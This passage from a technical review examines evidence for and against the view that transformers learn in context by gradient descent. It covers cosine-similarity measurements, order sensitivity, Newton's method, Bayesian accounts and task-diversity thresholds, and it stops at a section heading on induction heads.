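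These gaps are hard to reconcile with the idea that in-context learning and fine-tuning do the same thing. On SST-2, the smaller model must have classified at least 164 of the 872 validation sentences correctly in context but wrongly after fine-tuning. Its best learning rate for fine-tuning was also more than a thousand times higher on AGNews (0.2) than on SST-5 (0.00016). An implicit update would have to get a suitable step size for every task from the same frozen weights.

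### How similar the two methods looked

Dai and colleagues based their conclusion on several measures of similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning. The first compares only answers. Of the test cases that the model got wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning, in-context learning also got 85.6% right for the smaller model and 89.4% for the larger one.

Part of this agreement is unsurprising because in-context learning was usually right, with an average accuracy of about 76% over the six datasets for both models. The recall is 10 to 13 percentage points higher, so the two methods did tend to succeed on the same cases. But some cases may be easier to correct whatever the method, and the measure leaves out the cases that only in-context learning corrected.

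The second measure compares how prompt examples and fine-tuning change the output of the model's attention layers. At each layer, Dai and colleagues recorded the output vector for the last token without examples, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. They rescaled these vectors to a standard length and subtracted the vector without examples from the other two to get the two changes. The cosine of the angle between the changes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with about 0 for random updates.

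In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.186 is clearly different from chance, and Dai and colleagues concluded that the two methods tend to change the outputs in the same direction. But the angle between the two changes is still 79 degrees, and the component of either change along the other accounts for only about 3.5% of its squared length.

They also compared attention scores. With examples in the prompt, the smaller model's scores on the tokens of the new input had a cosine similarity of 0.338 with those of the original model and 0.442 with those of the fine-tuned one. For the larger model, they were 0.355 and 0.434. Prompting and fine-tuning also ranked the tokens of the examples in a somewhat similar order, with rank correlations of 0.193 for the smaller model and 0.214 for the larger.

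Blaine considers random updates a poor baseline. A random change usually makes a model worse, whereas both in-context learning and fine-tuning improve it. Two changes that improve a model on the same task may resemble each other more than either resembles a random change, even if entirely different processes produce them.

As further support, Dai and colleagues modified attention to imitate momentum, a training technique that adds a fading average of earlier gradients to each step. Treating values as gradients, they added a fading sum of earlier values to the output of attention. In models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity slightly, from 15.14 to 15.02 on texts of 1,024 tokens. Average accuracy on six few-shot tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. The modification seems useful, but the added sum has no keys and does not depend on the query, so it does not change the fast-weight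 matrix. It does give recent tokens more influence, which Dai and colleagues mention is known to help language modelling.

### Random vectors and untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the measurements with the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They first showed that rescaling the outputs before subtracting them can make unrelated changes look similar.

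Let $z$ be the output without examples. Suppose the examples add a random vector $r$ to it, and fine-tuning adds another random vector $r'$. In many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to $z$, so the two changes have a true similarity of about 0. Now let $r$ and $r'$ each be $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. By the Pythagorean theorem, $z + r$ and $z + r'$ are then twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the changes are

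$$\frac{z + r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad \frac{z + r'}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

Both changes now contain $-z$, because the rescaling has shrunk the original output by the same amount in each. Their cosine is

$$\frac{(r - z)^\top (r' - z)}{\lVert r - z\rVert\,\lVert r' - z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert \cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{1}{4}$$

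This is more than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. The size of the effect depends on the length of the random vectors. The same calculation gives about 0.15 if they are as long as $z$, and the score approaches 0.5 as they get longer.

With rescaling, Deutch and colleagues obtained an average of 0.187, almost exactly the original result. Without it, the average fell to 0.102.

They then ran the same comparison on models that cannot learn in context. One had random weights throughout. Another kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors for the tokens of the vocabulary) and the trained rescaling between layers. The table gives the similarity of attention outputs without the misleading rescaling:

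| Dataset | Pretrained model | Trained embeddings only | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On four of the five datasets, the untrained model scored at least as high as the pretrained one. An untrained model cannot have learned a learning algorithm, so its score must come from something else, perhaps the architecture or the text that both procedures use. A similar score from a pretrained model is therefore not evidence that it fine-tunes itself.

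The result for attention scores is less clear. Dai and colleagues had compared the raw scores, which resemble each other partly because they come from the same original model. Deutch and colleagues subtracted the scores obtained without examples and compared only the changes. On this measure, the pretrained model averaged 0.22 over the same five datasets and the untrained one 0.15. The untrained model was slightly ahead on two datasets but far behind on SST-5, with 0.05 against 0.31. Pretraining may produce some real similarity in how attention shifts, though the study covered only one pretrained model and mostly sentiment tasks.

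### Gradients from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, a layer's output depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, backpropagation carries the error from the end of the network back through the later layers, so the update to layer 3 of a 24-layer model depends on the weights of layers 4 to 24. During a forward pass, layer 3 has no access to the results of those layers and would need to approximate them internally to produce the same update.

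To see how much this matters, Deutch and colleagues designed a form of fine-tuning without the backward flow. It relies on the observation that one can often stop a language model at an intermediate layer and still read off a reasonable prediction. Their procedure has four steps for each token of the examples:

1. Take the hidden vector after the attention part of every layer.
2. Convert each of these vectors into a prediction of the next token, using the rescaling and the output matrix that normally follow the last layer.
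3. Calculate the error of every prediction separately.
4. Update each layer to reduce its own error, without passing any gradient to earlier layers.

If $U$ is the conversion in the second step and $\hat h_i^{\,\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \text{CE}\big(U(\hat h_i^{\,\ell}),\ \text{token}_{i+1}\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for language models. The hat marks that the inputs to the layer count as constants when the procedure computes the gradient.

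This layer-by-layer variant raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, improving it on every dataset except AGNews. The similarity of changes in attention scores rose from 0.267 to 0.336. Both similarities remain low, and Deutch and colleagues do not claim that language models use the variant. The variant's gradients were much larger than those of ordinary fine-tuning, which alone might have raised the similarities. They also found that the updates of the two procedures had little in common, with cosines of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets.

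The variant assumes that all layers express their predictions in the same form. Blaine discussed this assumption in a reply to comments on the forum post. Separate readouts for each layer would improve with depth in almost any network, including image classifiers, so a single readout that works at every layer would be better evidence for step-by-step updating. Readouts from one layer work fairly well on others, but they tend to lose more accuracy the farther apart the layers are. Blaine found this evidence suggestive but not convincing.

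All these tests concern gradient descent on the transformer's own weights, whereas the regression experiments of von Oswald and colleagues concern gradient descent on a small linear model. Deutch and colleagues therefore treat the idea that a language model fine-tunes itself as a separate, stronger claim. Their evidence against it does not settle whether language models take gradient steps on some smaller internal model.

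### Does the order of the examples rule out gradient descent?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi test both versions of the claim on LLaMA-7B. They distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in every transformer pretrained on natural data and for every well-defined task. The second is that some transformer weights make the two equivalent for a given task. They attribute the first to Dai and colleagues, and argue that the regression papers support only the second.

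The first hypothesis is so broad that one task or model could refute it, and Shen and colleagues concede that it may be too strong. Even if it is false, some language models could still use gradient descent on some tasks.

One argument against the claim is based on the order of the examples. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. But the output of a language model does depend on their order, partly because its attention runs from left to right, so in-context learning in these models cannot be full-batch gradient descent.

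This argument is valid, but it does not apply to gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time. Suppose a linear model starts at zero and has to learn the target 5 for both $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The learning rate is 1, and the new input is $(0, 1)$. The predictions are then:

| Procedure | Prediction if $(1, 0)$ comes first | Prediction if $(0.6, 0.8)$ comes first |
|---|---|---|
| One full-batch step | 2 | 2 |
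| One pass, one example at a time | 1.6 | 4 |
| Two passes | 2.18 | 3.04 |
| Twenty passes | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning that makes a single pass over the examples, and a single pass is very sensitive to their order. Deutch and colleagues point this out in reply to an earlier version of the argument. In theory, too, we would expect learning to happen one example at a time, because Ding and colleagues proved that left-to-right attention turns the regression construction into online gradient descent.

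Shen and colleagues were aware of this gap and tested two variants that process the examples in small batches: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. They put eight AGNews examples in ten random orders and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities varied. In-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than either variant at batch sizes of 1, 2 and 4. Results for GPT-J and Qwen-7B were similar.

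However, Shen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the examples, and took measurements every 20 epochs. As the table shows for a linear model, repeated passes can remove the effect of order almost completely, and they found that sensitivity to order declined as training went on. A language model reads its prompt only once, so the fair comparison would be with one pass, which they did not report. Their results count against gradient descent that cycles repeatedly through the examples, but we can learn little from them about a single pass.

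### Weights and outputs of LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights from the regression papers with those of real language models. If the construction by von Oswald and colleagues were scaled to the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. Shen and colleagues found far fewer weights close to zero in LLaMA-7B and GPT-J.

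This rules out a literal copy of the construction, but the models could still use the same algorithm. If we rotate all the token vectors and adjust the matrices accordingly, the layer performs the same gradient step with hardly any zeros in its weights. There is no reason for language models to store inputs and targets in separate coordinates, so we would not expect sparse matrices even if they did use gradient descent.

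They raise a second difficulty with the construction. Its fixed weights include the division of the update by the number of examples, $N$, so it suits only one prompt length and breaks down when there are no examples. A softmax partly solves this problem because it divides by the sum over all tokens, which gives each of $N$ tokens with equal scores a weight of $1/N$.

Between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining, GPT-J's weights kept changing while its in-context accuracy stayed about the same. Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning must be possible with a whole family of weights, so a proof for one particular setting is not enough. But many settings of the weights can implement the same algorithm, so this observation does not distinguish gradient descent from its alternatives.

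The direct comparison of outputs is more informative. They gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as training data. Some runs fine-tuned the whole model, while others changed only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where they guessed a smaller internal model might be. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most probable next tokens two versions of the model shared.

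In-context learning and fine-tuning shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. Fine-tuning only one layer did not improve the match. With a single example, one of the fine-tuning settings usually matched the accuracy of in-context learning, but it was a different setting for each dataset, and the two methods' probabilities still differed.

However, when Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuning runs with different learning rates and numbers of epochs, most pairs also had little overlap. The low overlap between in-context learning and fine-tuning shows that in-context learning does not produce the same outputs as these particular runs, but a different learning rate or a shorter run might have come closer.

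Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy with 8 and with 512 examples was:

| Dataset | 8 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed hundreds of examples to match in-context learning with a handful. They suspect that the model recognises the task from the examples and then uses what it learned in pretraining, while fine-tuning on so few examples overfits. Some of the low scores may reflect the answer format, because an answer counted as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the entire vocabulary. The gap between the two methods did not clearly change from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to LLaMA-7B.

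These results, together with the accuracy gaps that Dai and colleagues found after a single pass, make it very unlikely that a few-shot prompt has the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning on its examples. They are much weaker evidence against gradient descent on a smaller internal model, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the many places where such a model might be.

### Tests on other tasks and newer models

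A different test checks whether the model learns more from surprising examples, as gradient descent would. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, borrowed this test from research on human language. English speakers can say "gave the child a book" or "gave a book to the child", and each verb tends to favour one form. People are more likely to use a form they have just encountered, especially if it was unusual for the verb.

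A gradient step on the usual language-model loss behaves the same way. In a choice between two forms, the push towards the observed form is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. An observed form with a probability of 10% therefore gets nine times the push of one with 90%.

Zhou and colleagues found that language models learn more from surprising examples in context, and concluded that in-context learning can be seen as a form of error-driven learning. This is some of the best evidence for a similarity with gradient descent in pretrained models. But other methods, including Bayesian inference, also learn more from surprising data. The title of the first version, *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Gradient-Based Learning?* (2024), was therefore more specific than the evidence allows, and "error-driven" describes the finding better.

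*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), by the same researchers, looked for the mechanism in Llama models. They extracted the hidden vectors that a model forms at the verb after reading several sentences of one form, then added them to the model's computation on a new sentence without that context. The model again preferred the form used in the earlier sentences, but the error-driven effect was missing, since unusual combinations of verb and form no longer had a stronger effect. The vectors did contain information about how surprising each combination was, and editing this information changed the model's preferences. The researchers extracted vectors at only one position in the sentence, so the missing part of the process may take place elsewhere.

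Nobody appears to have repeated the original measurements of Dai and colleagues on language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025), by a team that includes two of the researchers who had tested LLaMA-7B. *IA2* compared the outputs of attention layers in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models when the prompt contained examples with their outputs after fine-tuning on the same examples. The outputs were fairly similar in the first and last layers but not in the middle ones, where the researchers expect the model to process the examples as a whole.

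They also trained models to reproduce the in-context attention outputs without any examples in the prompt. The resulting weight changes shared almost no directions with those from ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that a weight change can partly imitate a few-shot prompt, but that fine-tuning on the correct answers does not normally produce that change. Like Shen and colleagues, they trained until the models had converged, so their results do not cover the single-pass case either.

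*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by examining how hidden vectors cluster while a model answers questions. Few-shot prompts and fine-tuning created very different internal structures, even though they often improve performance by similar amounts. In the second half of the network, the vectors clustered more clearly by answer with fine-tuning than with few-shot prompting.

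*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) did find a similarity in a different kind of task. Models were shown eight earlier answers to the same prompt, each with a score. The study compared the resulting changes in the answers' probabilities with those produced by one step of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-scoring answers more probable. For Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models, the cosines between the two sets of changes were above 0.45. These cosines are higher than those for attention outputs, but the measures are not comparable. Each comparison involves only eight numbers, and any method that favours high-scoring answers would tend to change them in a similar direction.

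## Which learning algorithm small transformers acquire, 2022–2026

A small transformer that predicts well from its examples could be using gradient descent or any of several other methods for fitting a linear model. To tell the methods apart, researchers need cases where the methods' predictions differ, such as noisy targets, inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, or training on only a few tasks.

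### Gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, first proved that a transformer can run two quite different algorithms. They built both from simple operations that a single layer can perform, such as copying part of a vector to a later position or multiplying two parts of a vector. A fixed number of layers can then take a gradient step on one example. The other algorithm computes ridge regression directly:

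$$\hat w = (S + \rho I)^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i y_i, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top$$

Here $\rho$ is the penalty on large weights, and $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary least squares. The inverse is the difficult part to compute. Akyürek and colleagues used the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse each time an example arrives.

Suppose the penalty is close to zero and the examples are $(1, 0)$ and then $(0.6, 0.8)$, both with target 5. After the first example the weights are $(5, 0)$, which predict 3 for the second input, an error of 2. The delta rule would add $2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and give $(6.2, 1.6)$, which no longer fits the first example. The corrected inverse encodes that the first example has already determined the first weight, so the exact method changes only the second weight and gives $(5, 2.5)$, which fits both examples.

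Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems with 8-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of nearest-neighbour methods, one gradient step on all examples, one pass of gradient descent using one example at a time, ridge regression and least squares. On noiseless data, their best model, which had 16 layers, agreed with least squares much more closely than with the other methods. With fewer than 8 examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the model's predictions still matched those of the shortest one, which is the conventional least-squares solution.

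With noisy targets, the best possible predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights. At every noise level tested, the transformer matched ridge regression with this penalty more closely than with any other.

Models with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Even so, the one-layer models matched a gradient step poorly, perhaps because inputs and targets arrived as separate tokens and one layer cannot both pair them and learn from the pairs. The result for two to four layers does not rule out gradient descent, because a few gradient steps from zero keep the weights small, much as a ridge penalty does, and the comparison included only a single step on the full set of examples.

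The trained models cannot have used the exact construction from the proof. That construction handles one example at a time, so 40 examples would need at least 40 layers. It also has to store a matrix, which has 64 entries for 8-dimensional inputs, but trained models came close to ridge regression with hidden vectors of only 16 entries.

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on a model for 4-dimensional problems. The probes could read the sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. Small nonlinear probes read both quantities better than linear ones did, although the constructions store them in a linearly readable form. We would expect this order from a regression algorithm, but it does not identify which one the model uses, because gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all use the sum.

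### Newton's method on an ill-conditioned problem

Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means that it uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also use the curvature, or how the slope changes as the weights change. In linear regression the curvature is $S$, and multiplying by its inverse leads straight to the solution. Newton's iteration approximates this inverse using only multiplication and subtraction, operations that attention layers can perform:

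$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i y_i$$

If $S$ is 4 and the first guess for its inverse is 0.1, the next guesses are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each step squares the relative error, whereas a step of gradient descent multiplies it by a constant factor.

The difference matters most for ill-conditioned problems, in which the largest eigenvalue of $S$ is much greater than the smallest. Suppose the two examples are $(10, 0)$ with target 10 and $(0, 1)$ with target 1. The correct weights are $(1, 1)$, and $S$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1. A gradient step multiplies the error in the first weight by $1 - 100\eta/N$ and the error in the second by $1 - \eta/N$. If $\eta/N$ exceeds 0.02, the first weight diverges. If $\eta/N$ is 0.01, the first weight is correct after one step, but the error in the second shrinks by only 1% per step.

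Now let Newton's iteration start from $M_0 = 0.01\,I$. The predictions for the new input $(0, 1)$, whose true target is 1, are:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Gradient descent needs 459 steps to reach 0.99. At one step per layer, a 12-layer transformer would reach the answer using Newton's iteration but would still be far from it using gradient descent.

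From this starting point, $k$ Newton iterations give the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps. The two methods pass through the same solutions at different speeds, so a model's close match to one intermediate solution doesn't show which one it uses. That has to be inferred from how much progress the model makes per layer.

### Progress from layer to layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, measured this progress in a 12-layer GPT-2 model trained on 20-dimensional problems. They froze the model and trained a separate output layer at every depth to get a prediction after each layer. For each prediction, they found how many gradient steps, and how many Newton iterations, produced errors most similar to the prediction's.

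Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers added little because the predictions had almost reached the least-squares solution.

The researchers repeated the test on ill-conditioned data, where half the input variances were 100 and half were 1. The directions changed with every prompt, so the slow weights could not store a correction for them. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer performed as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for inputs with equal variances.

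This is strong evidence against the model taking one ordinary gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's iteration, because progress also matched BFGS, another method that estimates curvature. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers, but the trained model's progress matched about three iterations per layer, so it must have been doing something else. The separate output layers are probes, so they cannot show that each layer builds on the previous layer's prediction.

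Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, found a similar speed in models with linear attention. The outputs of models with one to six layers lay between those of Newton's method and a third-order version, which cubes the error at each step instead of squaring it. Linear attention multiplies three quantities that all depend on the layer's input, so one layer can turn an input matrix $A$ into $A^3$, and two layers can produce $A^9$. Two Newton iterations reach $A^7$ and two third-order iterations reach $A^{17}$. A gradient step raises the highest power by only one, so a deep model that took one plain gradient step per layer would leave much of its layers' computing capacity unused.

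First- and second-order methods are less distinct than these comparisons imply. GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues fitted to their deeper models, needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. Fu and colleagues note a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can approximate the inverse implicitly and converge at second-order rates. Whether such a method counts as gradient descent is partly a matter of definition, but it differs from the plain gradient descent used to train neural networks.

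Giannou and colleagues also extended the theory to logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes. The curvature of the loss now depends on the current weights, so each Newton step must compute and invert a new matrix. Their construction uses at least 11 layers per step, and the layers must be very wide to reach high accuracy. Trained transformers approximated the solution with fewer layers than the construction needs.

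The trained models stopped matching Newton's iteration outside the training range. Giannou and colleagues varied one coordinate of the new input while keeping the examples fixed. A linear model's predictions would then follow a straight line, whether it was fitted by gradient descent or Newton's iteration. The trained models' predictions followed the line for values between about −15 and 15, which covered at least 99% of the training data, but departed from it outside that range. Models with layer normalisation, the rescaling of vectors used in most transformers, were more accurate within the range but produced spikes outside it. The trained models had therefore learned to approximate linear regression well only for inputs like those seen in training.

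### Examples read from left to right

Ding and colleagues derived that left-to-right attention is limited to online gradient descent, which favours the latest example over earlier ones. Trained transformers seem to avoid this limitation. Akyürek and colleagues' models also process examples from left to right, but with noisy targets their predictions matched ridge regression fitted to all the examples so far.

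Fu and colleagues tested the difference by training an LSTM on the same problems. The LSTM did much better on recent examples than on older ones, as online gradient descent does, and its overall error was much higher than the transformer's. They suggest that the LSTM's limited memory forces it to learn roughly one example at a time, while attention gives a transformer access to all earlier examples at once.

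Ding and colleagues' result therefore limits one construction, not every transformer that reads from left to right. With the Sherman–Morrison method, a model can read each example once and still fit all of them if it also stores which directions the earlier examples have determined. It is less clear how trained models do this in so few layers. Fu and colleagues' proof lets all tokens attend to each other and replaces the softmax with a simpler function, so it does not cover the model they trained.

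### Bayesian inference over tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an account that does not mention gradients. Documents tend to stay coherent over long stretches, so a model can better predict the next words by inferring the hidden concept behind the text. In a few-shot prompt, it would infer the concept that the examples share. Xie and colleagues created a small artificial dataset called GINC, on which both transformers and LSTMs learned in context. The order of the examples affected performance, and a prompt without examples sometimes worked better than one with a few. Sensitivity to order, which Shen and colleagues used to argue against gradient descent in language models, is thus also compatible with the Bayesian account.

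Regression makes the idea precise. Suppose every training prompt used one of $K$ weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(K)}$, and the noise in the targets has variance $\sigma^2$. The best prediction averages these vectors according to how well each explains the examples:

$$\hat w = \sum_{m=1}^{K} p_m w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^{(m)\top}x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^{(l)\top}x_i)^2\big)}$$

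If the training weights instead came from a normal distribution, with a new vector for every prompt, the best prediction would be ridge regression. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the noise variance is 0.25, and every example in the prompt has input 1 and target 1.8. A model trained only on the slopes 1 and 3 should then infer very different slopes from a model trained on normally distributed slopes with variance 1:

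| Training tasks | Slope inferred from 1 example | Slope inferred from 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| slopes 1 and 3 only | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| normally distributed slopes | 1.44 | 1.76 |

The first model was not trained on a slope of 1.8, so more examples increase its confidence in the wrong slope. It is recognizing a task from its training, while the second model learns a new one.

The Bayesian account describes which answer the model gives, and gradient descent describes a way to compute an answer, so both can be true. Akyürek and colleagues refer to the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses. The slope 1.44 in the table is the Bayesian answer for normally distributed slopes. Gradient descent on the squared error with the corresponding penalty can converge to it from zero, passing through 0.72, 1.08 and 1.26. Newton's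 iteration and the Sherman–Morrison formula give the same number. The two accounts conflict only if the model stops before it reaches the Bayesian answer, or if it behaves as though it had been trained on other tasks.

### How many tasks the training data contains

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether transformers recognise old tasks or learn new ones. They drew a fixed set of 8-dimensional weight vectors and used only these as training tasks, with fresh inputs and noise in every prompt. They then evaluated an 8-layer transformer on both familiar and new tasks, giving it up to 16 examples.

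With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the Bayesian average over those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the Bayesian formula predicts, so it solved new tasks far better than the Bayesian average would have.

Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training prompts per task to find how many tasks it takes to change what the model learns. They found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training made the model specialise in the tasks it had seen. Above it, more training on the same tasks brought the model closer to ridge regression, which is surprising because the average over the training tasks would have given a lower training loss.

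A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Weight decay, which pushes the slow weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. As the number of input dimensions increased from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only about in proportion, although the number of tasks needed to cover all possible directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

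In the title, "non-Bayesian" means not Bayesian with respect to the training distribution. Ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer for normally distributed weights, so the result refutes the idea that the model always treats its training tasks as the only possible ones, but not Bayesian descriptions in general. It also limits the gradient-descent account, because a model trained on few tasks mixes stored solutions instead of fitting a new one. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise found that a single linear layer matched gradient descent only after training on enough different tasks.

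### Softmax classifiers and kernel gradient descent

Most of the evidence that small transformers acquire gradient descent comes from models with linear attention trained on numerical targets. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studied a single attention layer that classifies points on a sphere. Each prompt had its own hidden class vectors, and each point belonged to the class with the nearest vector. The model had to classify a new point using the labelled points in the prompt.

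Let $y_i$ now be a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With five classes, a classifier that starts with all weights at zero gives every class a probability of 1/5, so its error on example $i$ is $y_i - 1/5$. The subtracted 1/5 changes all class scores equally and doesn't affect the final probabilities. One gradient step therefore amounts to adding up the labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the new point. A linear attention layer can compute this sum with the labels as values.

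With softmax, the similarity becomes $\exp(x_i^\top x_*/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For vectors of length one, this is proportional to the radial basis function kernel, a standard measure of closeness. The layer then takes a gradient step in this kernel's feature space. Softmax also divides by the sum of all similarities, and Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a learning rate that adapts to the context. The rate is lower when many examples lie near the new point.

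Trained layers of both types behaved like the corresponding constructions. Softmax attention performed better on difficult versions of the task, and both the shape of the kernel and the adaptive learning rate were important for its success. The work extends the gradient-descent description to an ordinary softmax head and to a loss like the one used for language models.

The description still covers only one gradient descent step from zero, so kernel smoothing fits it equally well. Unlike an ordinary learning rate, the adaptive one depends on the new point as well as the examples. Dividing all class scores by the same sum changes the probabilities but not which class scores highest. No single updated classifier would give these probabilities for every new point.

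### Two circuits that compete during training

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) introduced a task that makes it easier to see when a transformer recognises a task and when it learns one. The training sequences come from a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, published in Physical Review X in November 2026, Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced how a two-layer transformer solves the 10-state version of this task.

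When training included many chains, the model learned to count transitions. In the sequence "a b a c a b a", the state a is followed twice by b and once by c, so the model should predict b next with a probability of about 2/3. The first layer gives each position information about the state before it. The second layer finds the positions right after earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states there. This mechanism is an induction head, and it also works for chains not in the training data.

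When training included few chains, the model instead learned to identify which chain a sequence came from. The first layer and its MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector. The last MLP combines the task vector with the current state to produce the probabilities stored for that chain. To test this, Gibson and colleagues ran the model on a sequence from one chain but inserted the task vector from another, and the model predicted according to the second chain.

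An additive fast-weight memory that stores each state under the one before it would contain a table of transition counts. One of the two circuits, the induction head, outputs the same counts as proportions. We could even describe the table as the result of one gradient step from zero weights. The other circuit only uses the context to select among predictions stored in the slow weights, so calling it gradient descent would not explain how it works.

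The switch between the circuits was sharp, at about 94 chains. Near this number, models that differed only in their random starting weights either developed an induction head early or did not develop one within 50,000 training steps. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already argued that such thresholds depend on which circuit learns faster, not on how much the model can memorise. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit learned. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the model the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold.

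A model that first learns an induction head may later stop using it. With somewhat more than 94 chains, the model first generalised to new chains and later switched to memorised ones. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence in regression, where models trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behave like ridge regression and then specialise. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such changes as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is.

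Models trained on more chains switched to memorisation later. Gibson and colleagues infer from how this delay grew that there is a second threshold, above which a model would never switch because it could not reliably store and retrieve so many chains. Capacity would then affect only whether generalisation lasts. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in regression seems closer to this second one, since it separates models that specialise with further training from those that do not.

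## What language models have been found to do with examples, 2022–2026

The small transformers of Gibson and colleagues solved their task with one of two circuits: an induction head, which continues repeated patterns, or a task vector, which identifies the task. Researchers had already found both in language models by switching off single attention heads, or moving an internal vector from one prompt to another, and measuring how the answers changed. These experiments do not assume a particular learning algorithm, so they independently test whether language models learn from examples by gradient descent.

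### Induction heads

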